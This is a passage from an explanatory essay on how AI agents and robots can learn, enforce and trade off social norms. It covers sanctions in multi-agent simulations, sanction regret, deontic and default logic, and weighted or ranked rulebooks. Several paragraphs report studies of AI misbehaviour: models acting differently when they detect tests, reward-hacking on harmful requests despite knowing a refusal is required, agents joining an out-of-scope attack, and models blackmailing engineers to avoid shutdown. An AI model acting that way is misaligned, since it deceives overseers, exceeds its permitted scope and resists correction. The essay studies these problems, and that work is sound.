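Under the simplest rule, a single report removed an agent for the rest of the simulation. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the specially trained bad agents filed many false reports, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the lake setting, most of the bad agents' reports were accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because a company that overfishes harms everyone, whereas a marketing agent gains by removing *any* rival. Agents told to win at all costs were less selective, and made so many accusations at the lake that most of the agents were gone within three rounds.

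Checking each report with a small language model before acting on it helped, but an agent whose accusation failed could make another. Ye and Steinhardt then tried removing any agent that made a false report. This sometimes worked very well, but it also expelled good agents for honest mistakes.

Their other two methods give each report a weight that depends on the reporter's record. If v is the number of its past reports that proved valid and f is the number that proved false, the weight is

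(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A newcomer's report has a weight of 2/3, which is just enough to trigger a check. Reports with less weight have to add up to 2/3 first. The weakness is that an agent can alternate true and false reports and never fall below one half. The last method therefore makes each false report count for more than the one before:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)).

If k is 3, a newcomer's first false report halves the weight of its next report to 1/3, and a second false report halves it again to 1/6. It would then take four reports of that weight to trigger a check. After ten true and ten false reports, an agent's weight would be 0.52 under the first formula and 0.07 under the second.

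The scores below measure how well each method removed the specially trained bad agents without removing good ones. A score of 1 means the method did no better than removing agents at random.

| What the platform does with a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the accused at once | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checks it first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Checks it and removes false accusers | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
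| Weights it by the reporter's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Does the same, with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Ye and Steinhardt report that their best method wrongly removed half as many good agents as the simplest rule, at the same rate of correct removals.

A population in which half the agents are bad is a severe test, and a real platform might need less protection. Some reports that Ye and Steinhardt counted as false may also have been true, because a language model labeled which agents had broken a norm, and a check with a stronger model showed that it missed some breaches.

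More importantly, the escalating penalty falls on agents that make false accusations, not on agents that break norms. Ye and Steinhardt measured which agents were removed, not whether any agents behaved better afterwards. Their results show that a platform can protect its users from bad agents, but not that sanctions reform those agents.

### Why agents might have to enforce human norms

Hadfield and her co-authors argue that AI agents should also help enforce norms among people. Much enforcement consists of ordinary people refusing to deal with someone who has behaved badly, and an agent that handles a person's dealings takes over that role.

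Suppose a haulage firm could save 15 points by cheating its drivers out of overtime pay (the numbers are invented). It has ten customers, and each would take away business worth 2 points if the cheating came out. The firm would lose 20 points, so it pays its drivers. Now suppose four of the customers hand their purchasing to agents that consider only price and delivery times. The firm would lose only 12 points, from the other six, so it would gain by cheating, even though nobody has changed their mind about overtime.

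This argument assumes that the human buyers would have punished breaches. If they also cared only about price, replacing them with agents makes no difference. The participants in Quebec said they would do nothing about most everyday breaches, so a robot that ignores bad manners is hardly less strict than the people around it. The argument is much stronger for agents that make thousands of business decisions, particularly where the people they replace used to turn down customers or suppliers on principle.

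An agent can also support enforcement without deciding who is guilty. Hadfield and her co-authors give an example in which many people on social media accuse a supplier of not paying its taxes, and another version in which a court has found the supplier guilty. The agent could refuse to buy from the supplier if a court has ruled against it, but only tell its employer if there are just accusations. This would preserve much of the deterrent and leave the question of guilt to an institution that hears evidence.

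### What could go wrong

False accusations matter more when the accused is a person. Ye and Steinhardt's simulated marketer loses some votes, but a real supplier could lose her livelihood. Checking each accusation with another model would help less if both models made the same mistakes. When ten human buyers judge a supplier separately and one makes a mistake, she loses one customer. If all ten use agents that run on the same model, she could lose all of them through one mistake, and the ten matching verdicts would look like strong evidence against her.

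The same arrangement would give a great deal of power to whoever controls the model. Organising a boycott among people requires persuading them one at a time, and many will refuse, whereas a developer could start one among agents by changing a line in the model's instructions. A boycott might also arise without anyone intending it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes "implicit social scoring" as a pattern that could emerge from interacting AI agents in social welfare.

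People may also resent a machine that tells them off, which is why Malle and Scheutz want robots to save their criticism for serious matters. People surveyed in Quebec seldom chose to rebuke an offender directly. In a group like that, a robot that rebuked every breach would break the group's norm about how to respond to one. But a care robot that sees a nurse about to skip a medication check should speak up, and it could do so by asking whether someone has already checked the dose.

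The risks of false accusation and concentrated power are stronger objections to letting AI agents impose penalties than to letting them raise concerns. A nurse questioned by a robot can explain that a colleague has already done the check, but a supplier may never find out why thousands of agents have stopped ordering from her. So it makes sense for agents to raise concerns more readily than they withdraw business, and to withdraw business mainly when a court or similar body has found wrongdoing.

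### How far sanctions can go alone

Sanctions can keep a bad agent away from the people it would harm, but they teach agents slowly. If people treated a robot the way the participants in Quebec said they would treat one another, they would seldom tell it directly that it had broken a norm, so it would learn slowly even if it kept a permanent record of every rebuke. Its operator could speed up the learning by regularly asking residents what bothers them and checking a week later whether the robot's behavior has changed.

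Harsher sanctions have drawbacks too. Like the networks that Li and colleagues penalised in the café, a care robot that learns only from penalties might learn that it is safest to stand still in the corridor. And if it knocks only to avoid penalties, it has no reason to knock on the door of a resident who can't complain.

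## Does a machine have to internalize norms?

An agent that weighs only sanctions will break a norm whenever the breach is worth more than the expected penalty. Suppose a care robot saves time worth 1 point by entering a room without knocking. Someone notices and complains about one such entry in ten, and each complaint takes 5 points off the robot's score. On average a breach is worth 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points, so the robot stops knocking. If it also deducts 1 point from its own score for every breach, noticed or not, a breach is worth −0.5 points and the robot knocks.

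This deduction is a crude version of the artificial guilt that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives further reasons to want something like it. The motives of AI agents may differ so much from people's that threats don't deter them, and very capable agents may be impossible to switch off. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described an "internal point of view", from which people treat the law as a standard for their own conduct. An agent with this point of view would, in theory, comply even without sanctions.

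### Counting the breaches nobody notices

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's terms, the robot that stopped knocking is competent, because it reaches its goals with few penalties, but not compliant, because it breaks the norm when it probably won't be penalized.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose to measure compliance by "sanction regret", which is the number of sanctionable actions an agent takes beyond what the group's equilibrium behaviour would involve. One way to write it is

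SR(π) = E_π[Σ γᵗvₜ] − E_π*[Σ γᵗvₜ].

Here π is the agent's way of choosing actions and π* is the equilibrium way of choosing them. If the group classes the action at step t as impermissible, vₜ is 1; otherwise it is 0. The discount γ makes later breaches count for less. If the robot walks in unannounced ten times in a week and an established carer would have done so twice, then with γ set to 1 the robot's sanction regret is 8, however many of the entries residents noticed.

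The measure counts every breach equally, so an unannounced entry weighs as much as a skipped medication check. It also requires someone to record breaches that nobody in the group noticed, which is easy in a simulation but hard in a care home.

Hadfield and her co-authors relate sanction regret to the "impartial spectator" of Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century philosopher and economist. Smith thought that people judge their own conduct by imagining how a fair-minded, well-informed observer would see it. He thought a moral person wants to avoid *deserving* blame, even if nobody will ever blame her.

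Sanction regret captures this only loosely, because it measures an act against the group's present standards rather than by whether the act deserves blame. *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (2023) lists two relevant objections to Smith's idea: the spectator takes on the biases of its society, and there is no clear procedure for consulting it. Sanction regret provides a procedure, but only by accepting the group's biases.

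The café test and the debate staged by Wynn and colleagues both measured competence, because breaking a rule always left the newcomer worse off. Neither shows what a model would do if it knew the rule and could safely ignore it.

### What internalization means in people

*How we learn social norms* describes internalization as following a norm from one's own motive, without surveillance or sanctions and even when others don't follow it. A person might internalize a norm by adding it to her existing moral values, by coming to see it as what the majority does, or by adopting it as a default for uncertain situations.

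These routes would lead to different behaviour at a bus stop where everyone else pushes. Someone who thinks queueing is fair would keep queueing. Someone who had internalized queueing as what the majority does might join the pushing, and someone who queues by default might continue until she had a reason to think about it. How people store a new norm is still unclear. In *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology*, the sociologist John Finley Scott points out that "internalization" is a metaphor, which suggests that something moves from outside the mind to inside it.

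Gonzalez-Cabrera's measure avoids the metaphor by tracking how much compliance varies with external rewards. Suppose two nurses wash their hands 95 per cent of the time when a supervisor is on the ward. When the supervisor leaves, one drops to 90 per cent and the other to 40. By this measure, the first has internalized the norm more fully, whatever mental process produces her behaviour.

Mathematical models try to separate the motives that this measure lumps together. Gavrilets (2021), in *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas*, modelled people who weigh several at once. *Modelling social norms* gives his formula for how much a person likes an action x:

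u(x) = A₀π − ½A₁(x − y)² − ½A₂(x − ỹ)² − ½A₃(x − x̃)² − ½A₄(x − G)²

Here x is how much a person gives to a common fund, π is her material payoff, y is what she thinks is right, ỹ is what she believes others think is right, x̃ is what she expects others to give, and G is what an authority recommends. The A's represent how much she cares about each.

Only the term with A₁ is fully internal. Suppose the other social terms are zero, she thinks giving 10 tokens is right, and she loses 1 point for each token she gives. She then gives 10 − 1/A₁ tokens, which is 8 if A₁ is 0.5 and 9 if A₁ is 1. If she loses 2 points per token, she gives 6 or 8 respectively. A stronger internal motive makes her less sensitive to the loss, but in this model never indifferent to it.

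### Why people might have evolved to care

Gavrilets and Richerson (2017) modelled how natural selection could favour internalizing norms, even though a person who passes up chances to profit by breaking norms seems bound to lose out to one who takes them. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* extends their model, with groups of 16 people who have more than 40 chances in their lives to take part in collective projects. *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies* builds on the same ideas. The modelled people choose the action with the highest utility, which combines their material payoff with the value they place on following the norm. An inherited trait sets how much the norm counts, but only material payoffs affect how many offspring they have. The trait can therefore spread only if people who care about the norm also end up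 materially better off.

Sanctions can lead people to internalize norms. Gonzalez-Cabrera describes accounts in which gossip, disapproval and ostracism favour people who learn what their group permits and come to want to comply. Someone who always judged the risks correctly would avoid these sanctions without caring about the norm, but people make mistakes. If a breach gains 1 point, the penalty is 5, and the real chance of detection is 0.3, each breach loses half a point on average. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.1 expects to gain half a point, so they will keep breaking the norm and losing points. Internalizing the norm prevents these losses.

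If this argument is right, internalizing norms is most useful when sanctions are frequent and hard to predict. A machine that predicts sanctions accurately would gain less from internalizing norms, so designers can't assume that a competent machine will also comply with them.

### Punishment that comes with a reason

How people are punished affects whether they keep cooperating afterwards. In *Punish and Voice* (2013), Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues had 144 students in Valencia play a public goods game in fixed groups of four. In each of 30 rounds, every player chose how many of 20 tokens to put into a common fund and then saw what the others had given.

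The groups differed only in rounds 11 to 20. In some groups, members could pay one token to take three from another member. In others, they could send a message of the form "One should contribute X", with one of three reasons: that everyone would be better off, that it is what one should do, or that there would be consequences otherwise. The remaining groups could do both. The table gives the average contributions.

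| Allowed in rounds 11–20 | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Messages | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Both | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

Groups that could both punish and send messages contributed 36 per cent more in rounds 16 to 20 than groups that could only punish, and they punished much less (an average of 0.16 points per member, against 1.24). Messages alone worked well at first, but contributions fell when people could ignore the messages without consequence. Students in the punishment-only groups had to infer from their losses what the others wanted, which is another example of the attribution problem.

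In the last ten rounds nobody could punish or send messages, but the groups that had used both still gave more than twice as much as those that had only punished. Internalization is one possible explanation. Observation and expectation are others, because members could still see one another's contributions, and a group used to high contributions has reason to expect more of them. Contributions also fell by about five tokens in the groups that had used both, about as much as in the groups with messages alone, so the groups that had used both ended higher mainly because they had started higher. With 12 groups per condition, the results are also fairly uncertain.

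Andrighetto, Daniel Villatoro, Rosaria Conte and their co-authors then built simulated agents to explain the students' behaviour. Each agent has an individual drive, which favours actions that have benefited it before, and a normative drive, which grows with the norm's salience. Salience is how prominent the norm seems, based on what other agents do and communicate. The two drives conflict when cheating would benefit the agent, and the normative drive can outweigh the individual one if the norm is salient enough.

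The simulated groups showed the same pattern as the students, including the lasting advantage of combining punishment with messages. But once the punishment and messages stopped, cooperation fell faster among the agents than among the students. In this model, internalization fades without reinforcement, because an agent that repeatedly sees violations go unanswered gradually returns to calculating whether to comply.

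### What to look for in a trained model

Engineers can define internalization by behavior, saying that a model has internalized a norm to the extent that it keeps the norm when nobody is watching, when breaking it becomes more rewarding, and in settings unlike those it trained on. This definition doesn't require guilt or shame. Smith's spectator works partly through feelings, but a resident benefits equally from a robot that always knocks, whether or not the robot feels anything. If a model says it would be ashamed to walk in without knocking, that is poor evidence that it feels shame or has internalized the norm, since its training data contains many descriptions of shame.

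Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that some models behave better when they identify a situation as a test, although doing so often makes no difference and sometimes makes their behaviour worse.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model responded to new incentives after training on tasks with exploitable scoring. Before this training, the model answered 0.7 per cent of the harmful requests it was supposed to refuse. Afterwards, it answered 29 per cent of them when it could see that a grader would reward an answer, and it acknowledged in its reasoning that it should refuse. Knowing a limit also doesn't guarantee that a system will respect it. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, although agents recognised that the attack was out of scope.

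The most encouraging evidence is about how models behave in new settings. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) looked for ways to stop Anthropic's models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where earlier models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to an annotated summary of the study, training a model to explain why some actions are better than others reduced misbehaviour more than only showing it the right behaviour. Training on 3 million tokens (pieces of text) in which *users* faced ethical dilemmas and asked for advice worked as well as training on 84 million tokens that resembled the test.

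Giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself, so the model seems to have learned something more general than how to pass the test. One would hope for this result if reasons help a norm carry over to new situations, as the messages in Valencia seemed to help a norm last. But the result doesn't show that the model acts on those reasons, and researchers were still scoring everything it did. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that when narrow training leads to broader misbehaviour, common remedies can hide it, so a model may pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a particular cue appears in the context.

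### Can rewards teach a norm?

Baum and colleagues think that more of the same training can't solve the problem, because a reward can teach a norm only as a penalty to weigh against the gain from breaking it. The care robot's internal deduction of 1 point made a breach worth −0.5. If the robot is in a hurry and the time it saves is worth 2 points, the breach is worth +0.5 again. A higher deduction only raises the gain at which the robot breaks the norm.

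They argue that for some norms, the gain from breaking them shouldn't count at all. Their example is an email agent that negotiates for its employer and handles private messages. Closing a deal, however large, is no reason to reveal one of these messages. A threat to someone's safety might be a reason, because another norm then applies.

The second part of their argument is that training penalizes only the breaches it detects. An agent that never reveals a private message can therefore score lower than one that does so whenever it would help and nobody would notice. For example, if revealing a message is the only way to close the deal in 20 of 1,000 training negotiations, and reviewers would miss it each time, the second agent closes 20 more deals without incurring any more penalties (the numbers are invented). Increasing the penalty makes no difference, because the second agent is never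 penalized, and a bigger reward for closing deals increases its advantage.

Testing can't rule out an agent that follows norms only when it thinks it is being observed. Researchers may catch such an agent by staging situations that look unobserved, but a model that behaves well in them may have recognised the test. Looking inside the model could help, though researchers usually check such methods against observed behaviour, which brings back the same problem.

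Baum and colleagues are right that good test results can't prove that a model complies everywhere. But parents can also correct only what they notice, and many children still grow up to follow norms when no one is watching, so learning from noticed cases can produce more general habits. Baum and colleagues accept that a trained model might comply everywhere, and that a preference for simpler behaviour during learning would make this more likely. They also accept that training on documents that explain norms doesn't penalize breaches, although such documents contain no evidence about unnoticed conduct either. It is sensible for a regulator to treat improvements as better recognition of tests until someone shows otherwise, as they propose, but this rule isn't evidence of how models work.

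Heavy penalties can also do little to improve results. When penalties left one of Li and colleagues' simple networks mostly waiting in the café, the share of tests it passed rose only from 6.7 to 8.0 per cent. According to Robohub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour*, in some settings no choice of rewards works, and the agent either ignores the norm or keeps putting off its task.

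An agent can also keep norms and rewards separate. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that learns two numbers for each action, the expected reward and the expected number of violations. Among the actions with the fewest expected violations, it picks the one with the highest expected reward. If knocking brings 3 points and no violation, and walking in brings 50 points and one violation, the agent knocks.

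No reward can make such an agent break a norm it has been given. However, it would knock and wait even while a resident was choking, unless its designers had foreseen the exception. It also counts only the violations that its designers can specify and detect, so it may still commit others.

### Locks, habits and changing rules

For norms that no gain should override, Baum and colleagues recommend taking the choice away from the agent. Engineers could deny an agent access to files it shouldn't read. Software outside the email agent could hold every message to an unapproved recipient until a person had checked it. Engineers can test such barriers directly, because they work the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

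A barrier works best when a breach involves something that the software controls. It can stop the email agent from forwarding a private message, but may miss a hint about the contents in a message to an approved recipient. Baum and colleagues accept that norms a barrier can't fully enforce may need something like a disposition. Most social norms are of this kind. For example, no barrier can make a care robot lower its voice when someone is upset.

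A disposition can also outlast the norm it came from. In Gavrilets's model, people's sense of what is right gradually moves towards what they do, what others do and what authorities promote. If it moves a tenth of the remaining distance at each step, it takes about seven steps to get halfway. Suppose the residents no longer want a robot to knock at night because it wakes them up. A robot that knocks only to avoid complaints could stop as soon as it expects knocking to cause one, whereas a robot that has internalized knocking may go on waking people for weeks.

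It would be better for the robot to internalize a general motive to follow the norms of whatever group it is in, and to look up or learn the particular norms. Sripada and Stich's account of people similarly separates a changeable store of norms from a more lasting motive to comply. But a robot with this motive would follow bad norms as readily as good ones. If the staff have an unwritten rule to ignore a resident who often calls out at night, the robot would ignore her even when it was alone on the corridor. A robot that was told to help residents, and followed the staff's norms only to avoid their disapproval, might at least go to her when they were out of earshot.

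## How can a machine choose when norms conflict?

A robot that has internalized two norms still has to choose between them when it can't follow both. *Think and Do the Right Thing* (Scheutz and Malle, 2014) gives the example of a robot that looks after a largely immobile patient at home. It has to keep her pain as low as possible, and it has to get a remote supervisor's permission before giving her any medication. When she is in excruciating pain, the robot offers to help her find a more comfortable position, but she asks for a painkiller. The robot knows that the drug is appropriate and would do her no harm, but it can't reach the supervisor because the wireless connection is down.

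A sensible first step is to look for a way to keep both norms. In Scheutz and Malle's early software, the robot has a list of forbidden actions. If its plan includes one, it searches for another action or plan that would achieve the same goal. If it finds none, a separate moral reasoner decides whether to override the ban. This leaves open how the moral reasoner should decide.

### Why standard deontic logic fails

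Standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation and permission, includes an axiom that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* calls "No Conflicts", which says that nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. The robot ought to give the painkiller because the patient is in pain, but ought not to give it because it has no permission. In standard deontic logic, this is a contradiction, from which any conclusion can be derived.

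Dropping the axiom doesn't help. Nair and Horty (2014) explain why in *The Logic of Reasons*, using two rules of inference that seem harmless. First, if someone ought to do one thing, and doing it entails doing another, she ought to do the other too. For example, drivers who ought to stay below 50 miles per hour also ought to stay below 100. Second, two obligations combine into one if it is possible to meet both. A citizen who must either join the army or do alternative service, and whose religion forbids her to join the army, ought to do alternative service.

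Applied to the robot, the two rules lead to this:

1. The robot ought to give the painkiller.
2. The robot ought not to give the painkiller.
3. From 1, it ought to give the painkiller or throw the patient's phone out of the window, because giving the painkiller is enough to make that true.
4. From 2 and 3, it ought to do one or the other, and not give the painkiller.
5. So it ought to throw the phone out of the window.

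The same steps would justify any other conclusion, so one conflict makes every conclusion about the robot's duties worthless. Giving up either rule would prevent this, but the robot needs both rules for ordinary cases like the speed limit.

Scheutz and Malle mention another way to resolve the conflict, the principle that "ought" implies "can". The robot can't obtain permission, so it has no obligation to obtain it, and they suggest that it may then also drop the ban on giving medication without permission. The second step is doubtful because the robot can easily obey the ban by not giving the drug. If the ban lapsed whenever the connection failed, the robot would be free to dispense anything just when nobody was supervising it.

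The philosopher Roderick Chisholm pointed out in 1963 that standard deontic logic also has trouble with duties that arise from breaking another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* illustrates the problem with a broken promise, but the care robot can illustrate it too. Suppose the robot gives the drug without permission. Let w mean that it withholds the drug and r that it reports an unauthorised dose.

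| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| It ought to withhold the drug | O(w) |
| It ought to be that if it withholds the drug, it doesn't report a dose | O(w → ¬r) |
| If it doesn't withhold the drug, it ought to report the dose | ¬w → O(r) |
| It doesn't withhold the drug | ¬w |

These four statements are compatible in ordinary language, but when they are written in logical symbols, the first two imply that the robot ought not to report a dose and the last two imply that it ought to.

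Philosophers have proposed many repairs. Carmo and Jones distinguish ideal from actual obligations. Ideally, the robot withholds the drug and has nothing to report, but once it has decided to give the drug, its actual obligation is to report the dose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action, and treats both as ordinary obligations that apply at different times. This suits a robot that plans ahead, because it can store "withhold" for before the dose and "report" for afterwards. It helps less when the breach and the remedy happen together, as when a robot that has to speak during quiet hours ought at least to speak softly.

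### Norms that hold by default

People usually treat social norms as defeasible, meaning they follow a norm unless something more important gets in the way. The philosopher John Horty models such norms with default logic, which comes from computer science. A default is a rule that supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. The logic selects sets of conclusions that use as many defaults as possible without contradiction, according to a review of Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

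The care robot has two defaults: give the drug if the patient is in pain, and don't give it if there is no permission. When both apply, they produce two acceptable sets of conclusions, one in which the robot gives the drug and one in which it doesn't. Neither set includes a conclusion about the phone, so the conflict does not spread to unrelated conclusions. If the permission default has priority, only the second set remains.

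Nair and Horty distinguish two ways to defeat a reason. A stronger reason for the opposite conclusion *rebuts* it. For example, learning that the patient was allergic to the drug would rebut the robot's reason to give it. Other information *undercuts* a reason by removing it from consideration. A note from the supervisor saying that mild painkillers need no permission during an outage would remove the reason for withholding one, though it wouldn't be a reason to give one.

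A machine can use various policies to decide which of two conflicting norms takes priority. A specific norm usually beats a general one, national law beats local law, and a direct order beats a standing order. These policies can themselves conflict. In *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025), Andy, an employee, must not give confidential information to other companies, but must share information about a joint project with one of them. He shares the project information if specific norms take priority, but withholds it if confidentiality does. The paper proposes a method meant to work with whichever policy a designer chooses.

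In *Reasons as Defaults*, Horty uses default reasoning to set the priorities themselves. A care company might have a rule that its medication policy outranks its comfort policy, and the robot could use this rule to rank the two norms unless a law overrode it. This is closer to how lawyers argue than a fixed list would be. But a patient who badly wants a drug could also try to talk the robot into a different ranking, and might succeed.

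Ranking reasons one against another can also miss how they add up. In Nair and Horty's example, Max wouldn't go to an inconvenient wedding to see only his aunt Olive or only his aunt Petunia, but seeing both would be worth the trip. If the inconvenience outranks each aunt and reasons are compared only one at a time, the wrong conclusion follows that he should stay home. Reasons don't always add up, though. Two symptoms might each be a reason to give a certain drug, but together suggest a different disease for which the drug is wrong.

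The care robot has the same difficulty as Max. Most people would probably let the patient wait a minute for the supervisor's permission, but that doesn't mean they would let her wait all day.

### Putting a price on each breach

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, deal with this by giving each norm a weight. At every time step, the robot may keep or suspend each of its norms, and suspending one costs its weight. The robot then looks for the plan with the lowest expected value of

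Σ γᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t),

where γ, the discount on later breaches, is slightly below 1.

In one test, a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot had four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't interrupt people who are talking (5), don't get damaged (200), and don't let people get injured (40,000). When the robot finds a puddle that would damage it, it waits three steps for the water to evaporate. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97, compared with 200 for damage. When the robot finds broken glass, a person has a one in eight chance of walking in at each step, so leaving the glass for even one step carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. The robot therefore vacuums up the glass and accepts the damage.

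If the robot can warn the person, it interrupts her phone call and leaves the glass on the floor. The penalty is about 104, made up of 4 for the likely interruption and 100 for a room that stays dirty forever. The 100 comes entirely from the discount factor γ, because 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If γ were 0.999, the penalty for the dirty room would be 1,000, and the robot would damage itself to clean up glass that no longer endangered anyone. Kasenberg and Scheutz accept that whether future breaches should count for less is debatable.

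To apply the method to the painkiller, suppose that giving it without permission carries a penalty of 3 and each period of pain carries a penalty of 1 (these numbers are invented), and ignore γ. The robot knows how long it will take to get permission.

| Robot | Permission takes 2 periods | Permission takes 5 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs the norms | Waits (2 is less than 3) | Gives the drug (3 is less than 5) |
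| Always ranks permission first | Waits | Waits |
| Always ranks pain relief first | Gives the drug | Gives the drug |

Only the first robot responds to how long the patient would suffer. It can also handle uncertainty about when permission will arrive. If permission has a 40 per cent chance of arriving in each period, the average wait is 2.5 periods and the robot waits. If the chance is 20 per cent, the average wait is 5 periods and it gives the drug. But it needs these probabilities, which Kasenberg and Scheutz assume it has, and a robot with a dead connection may be unable to estimate when the connection will come back.

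A robot that assigns weights to norms will break any norm if the gain is large enough, even one its designers never meant it to break. The robot that deducted points for not knocking has the same problem.

### Ranking the rules instead

Engineers of self-driving cars have tried to avoid such trades by ranking rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method used at the company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules in order of priority. Each outcome gets a score for how badly it breaks each rule, with 0 for full compliance. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked rule.

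A car about to hit an obstacle may cross a double line to avoid it, because the rule against collisions ranks higher. Censi and colleagues pay particular attention to what the car should do once it has to break a rule. Designers could score violations of a rule against hitting people by the energy transferred to their bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes as hard as it can. They could likewise score violations of a care robot's permission rule by the size of the unauthorised dose, so that a robot that had to break the rule would give the smallest dose that helped.

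If every rule has its own rank, the order is lexicographic: a lower rule matters only when the outcomes tie on all the higher ones. A robot that ranks permission first would therefore wait 500 periods as readily as five. The order can also produce odd results on the road. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead and can't avoid hitting one of them. If all collisions count equally, it swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and would crash at a lower speed. If collisions that would be its own fault rank higher, it stays in its lane and crashes at a higher speed into a vehicle that is on the wrong side of the road.

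Engineers can also merge rules of equal rank in a rulebook into one weighted sum, which allows trade-offs within a rank but not between ranks. The care robot's top rule could be "never exceed the safe dose", with a single rule below it that gives 3 penalty points for each unauthorised dose and 1 for each period of pain. The robot would then wait two periods for permission, but it would give a dose without permission rather than wait five. No amount of pain would lead it to give an overdose. This combination seems better for the painkiller case than weights or ranks alone. Anthropic's constitution has a similar structure, with a few hard constraints above a large area left to judgement.

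### Where the weights and ranks come from

All these methods need somebody to supply the priorities, and one source is what people say. In preliminary research, Malle and colleagues found that people broadly agree on how to order words such as "frowned upon" and "forbidden" by strength. This agreement is better evidence for ranks than for weights, and it concerns the strength of words rather than how people choose between two norms when they can't follow both.

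Designers could get a weight by asking nurses how long they would let the patient wait before giving the drug without permission. If they all said three periods, the weight of 3 would be right. If half of them said one period and half said five, the average would still be 3, but no nurse would have given that answer.

Behaviour can also indicate a norm's strength, which Malle and colleagues suggest estimating from how consistently people follow the norm, how forcefully they demand it and how harshly they react when someone breaks it. Each of these signs can mislead. Nurses may always get permission because the medicine cabinet is locked or they would otherwise lose their jobs. A robot that saw them wait four periods might conclude that permission mattered more than four periods of pain, even though the nurses disagreed with the rule and were afraid to break it.

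Censi and colleagues would learn some of the less important rules and priorities from data, such as how much space local drivers leave when they pass a parked car. But they think priorities about safety and liability should come from national or global regulation after public debate, not from engineers. The car that chooses the faster crash supports this view, since its passengers and the people it hits have a stake in how the manufacturer ranks fault against harm.

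Manufacturers could then add detail to a shared rulebook. Censi and colleagues prove that ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule at the bottom never reverses a choice that the original rulebook settled. But a forgotten safety rule belongs near the top, and adding it there could reverse earlier choices.

Language models might also supply priorities, because they are trained on so much writing about how people settle such conflicts, but the evidence for relying on them is not encouraging. On Rezaei and colleagues' videos, some of which involve conflicting norms, the best model of 2025 did far worse than people, though the score also depends on how well a model interprets the scene. In 2026, Baum and colleagues described a model that broke a norm for a reward while acknowledging that it should follow the norm. Asking a model which norm matters more may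 therefore not reveal which one it will follow.

A designer can at least check whether a model's choices are consistent by changing one detail at a time. If the model gives the painkiller when permission would take four periods but waits when it would take five, no fixed weighting of the norms can explain both choices. Its answer also shouldn't change when the designer rewords the case or reorders the options.

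### Conflicts nobody foresaw

Censi and colleagues gave their cars about 15 rules for a limited area of operation. They estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs, too many to consider one by one, so they suggest sorting the rules into about a dozen priority groups. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method is harder to scale because the computation grows exponentially with the number of norms. At each step, the robot can keep or suspend each norm, which gives 16 combinations for four norms and more than a million for 20.

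A complete set of ranks or weights gives an answer even for a pair of norms that nobody considered together, but the answer may be bad. A designer who gave the norm against unauthorised doses a weight of 3 was probably thinking of mild painkillers. If the patient asks for morphine, the robot will still use 3 unless someone has told it that the weight depends on the drug. Default logic has a similar gap, because a robot can't account for an exception that neither it nor its designers have identified.

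The other difficulty is that some norms may have no common scale. Nair and Horty discuss Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who felt that he ought to leave home to fight with the Free French and also that he ought to stay and look after his mother. His conflict differs from a tie, which a small advantage on either side would break. Someone who has accidentally promised a private dinner to each of two identical twins could toss a coin, but if one twin were slightly more eager, that would decide it. For the student, a small advantage such as a slightly better train to the front would not have been enough to decide between fighting and staying.

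A care robot could face a choice like his. Suppose that last month the patient, who is recovering from an addiction, made the robot promise never to give her this painkiller, whatever she said later. Now she is in severe pain and begs for it. It is hard to say how many periods of pain her earlier decision is worth, and one more minute of pain would not make the answer clearer. A robot that uses weights needs a number, so somebody would have to make one up, and the result would look more exact than it is.

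A rulebook can leave two conflicting norms unranked. Censi and colleagues let engineers decide how to fill such gaps, which is reasonable for a car's position in its lane but not for a promise to a patient. The robot should pass a decision about such a promise to someone who knows the patient, and its designers should give it more than one person to call.

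## When may a machine break a norm, and how should it answer for it?

If the robot calls everyone on its list and nobody answers, it has to decide for itself whether to break a norm. A line at a deli counter illustrates four reasons breaking one could be right.

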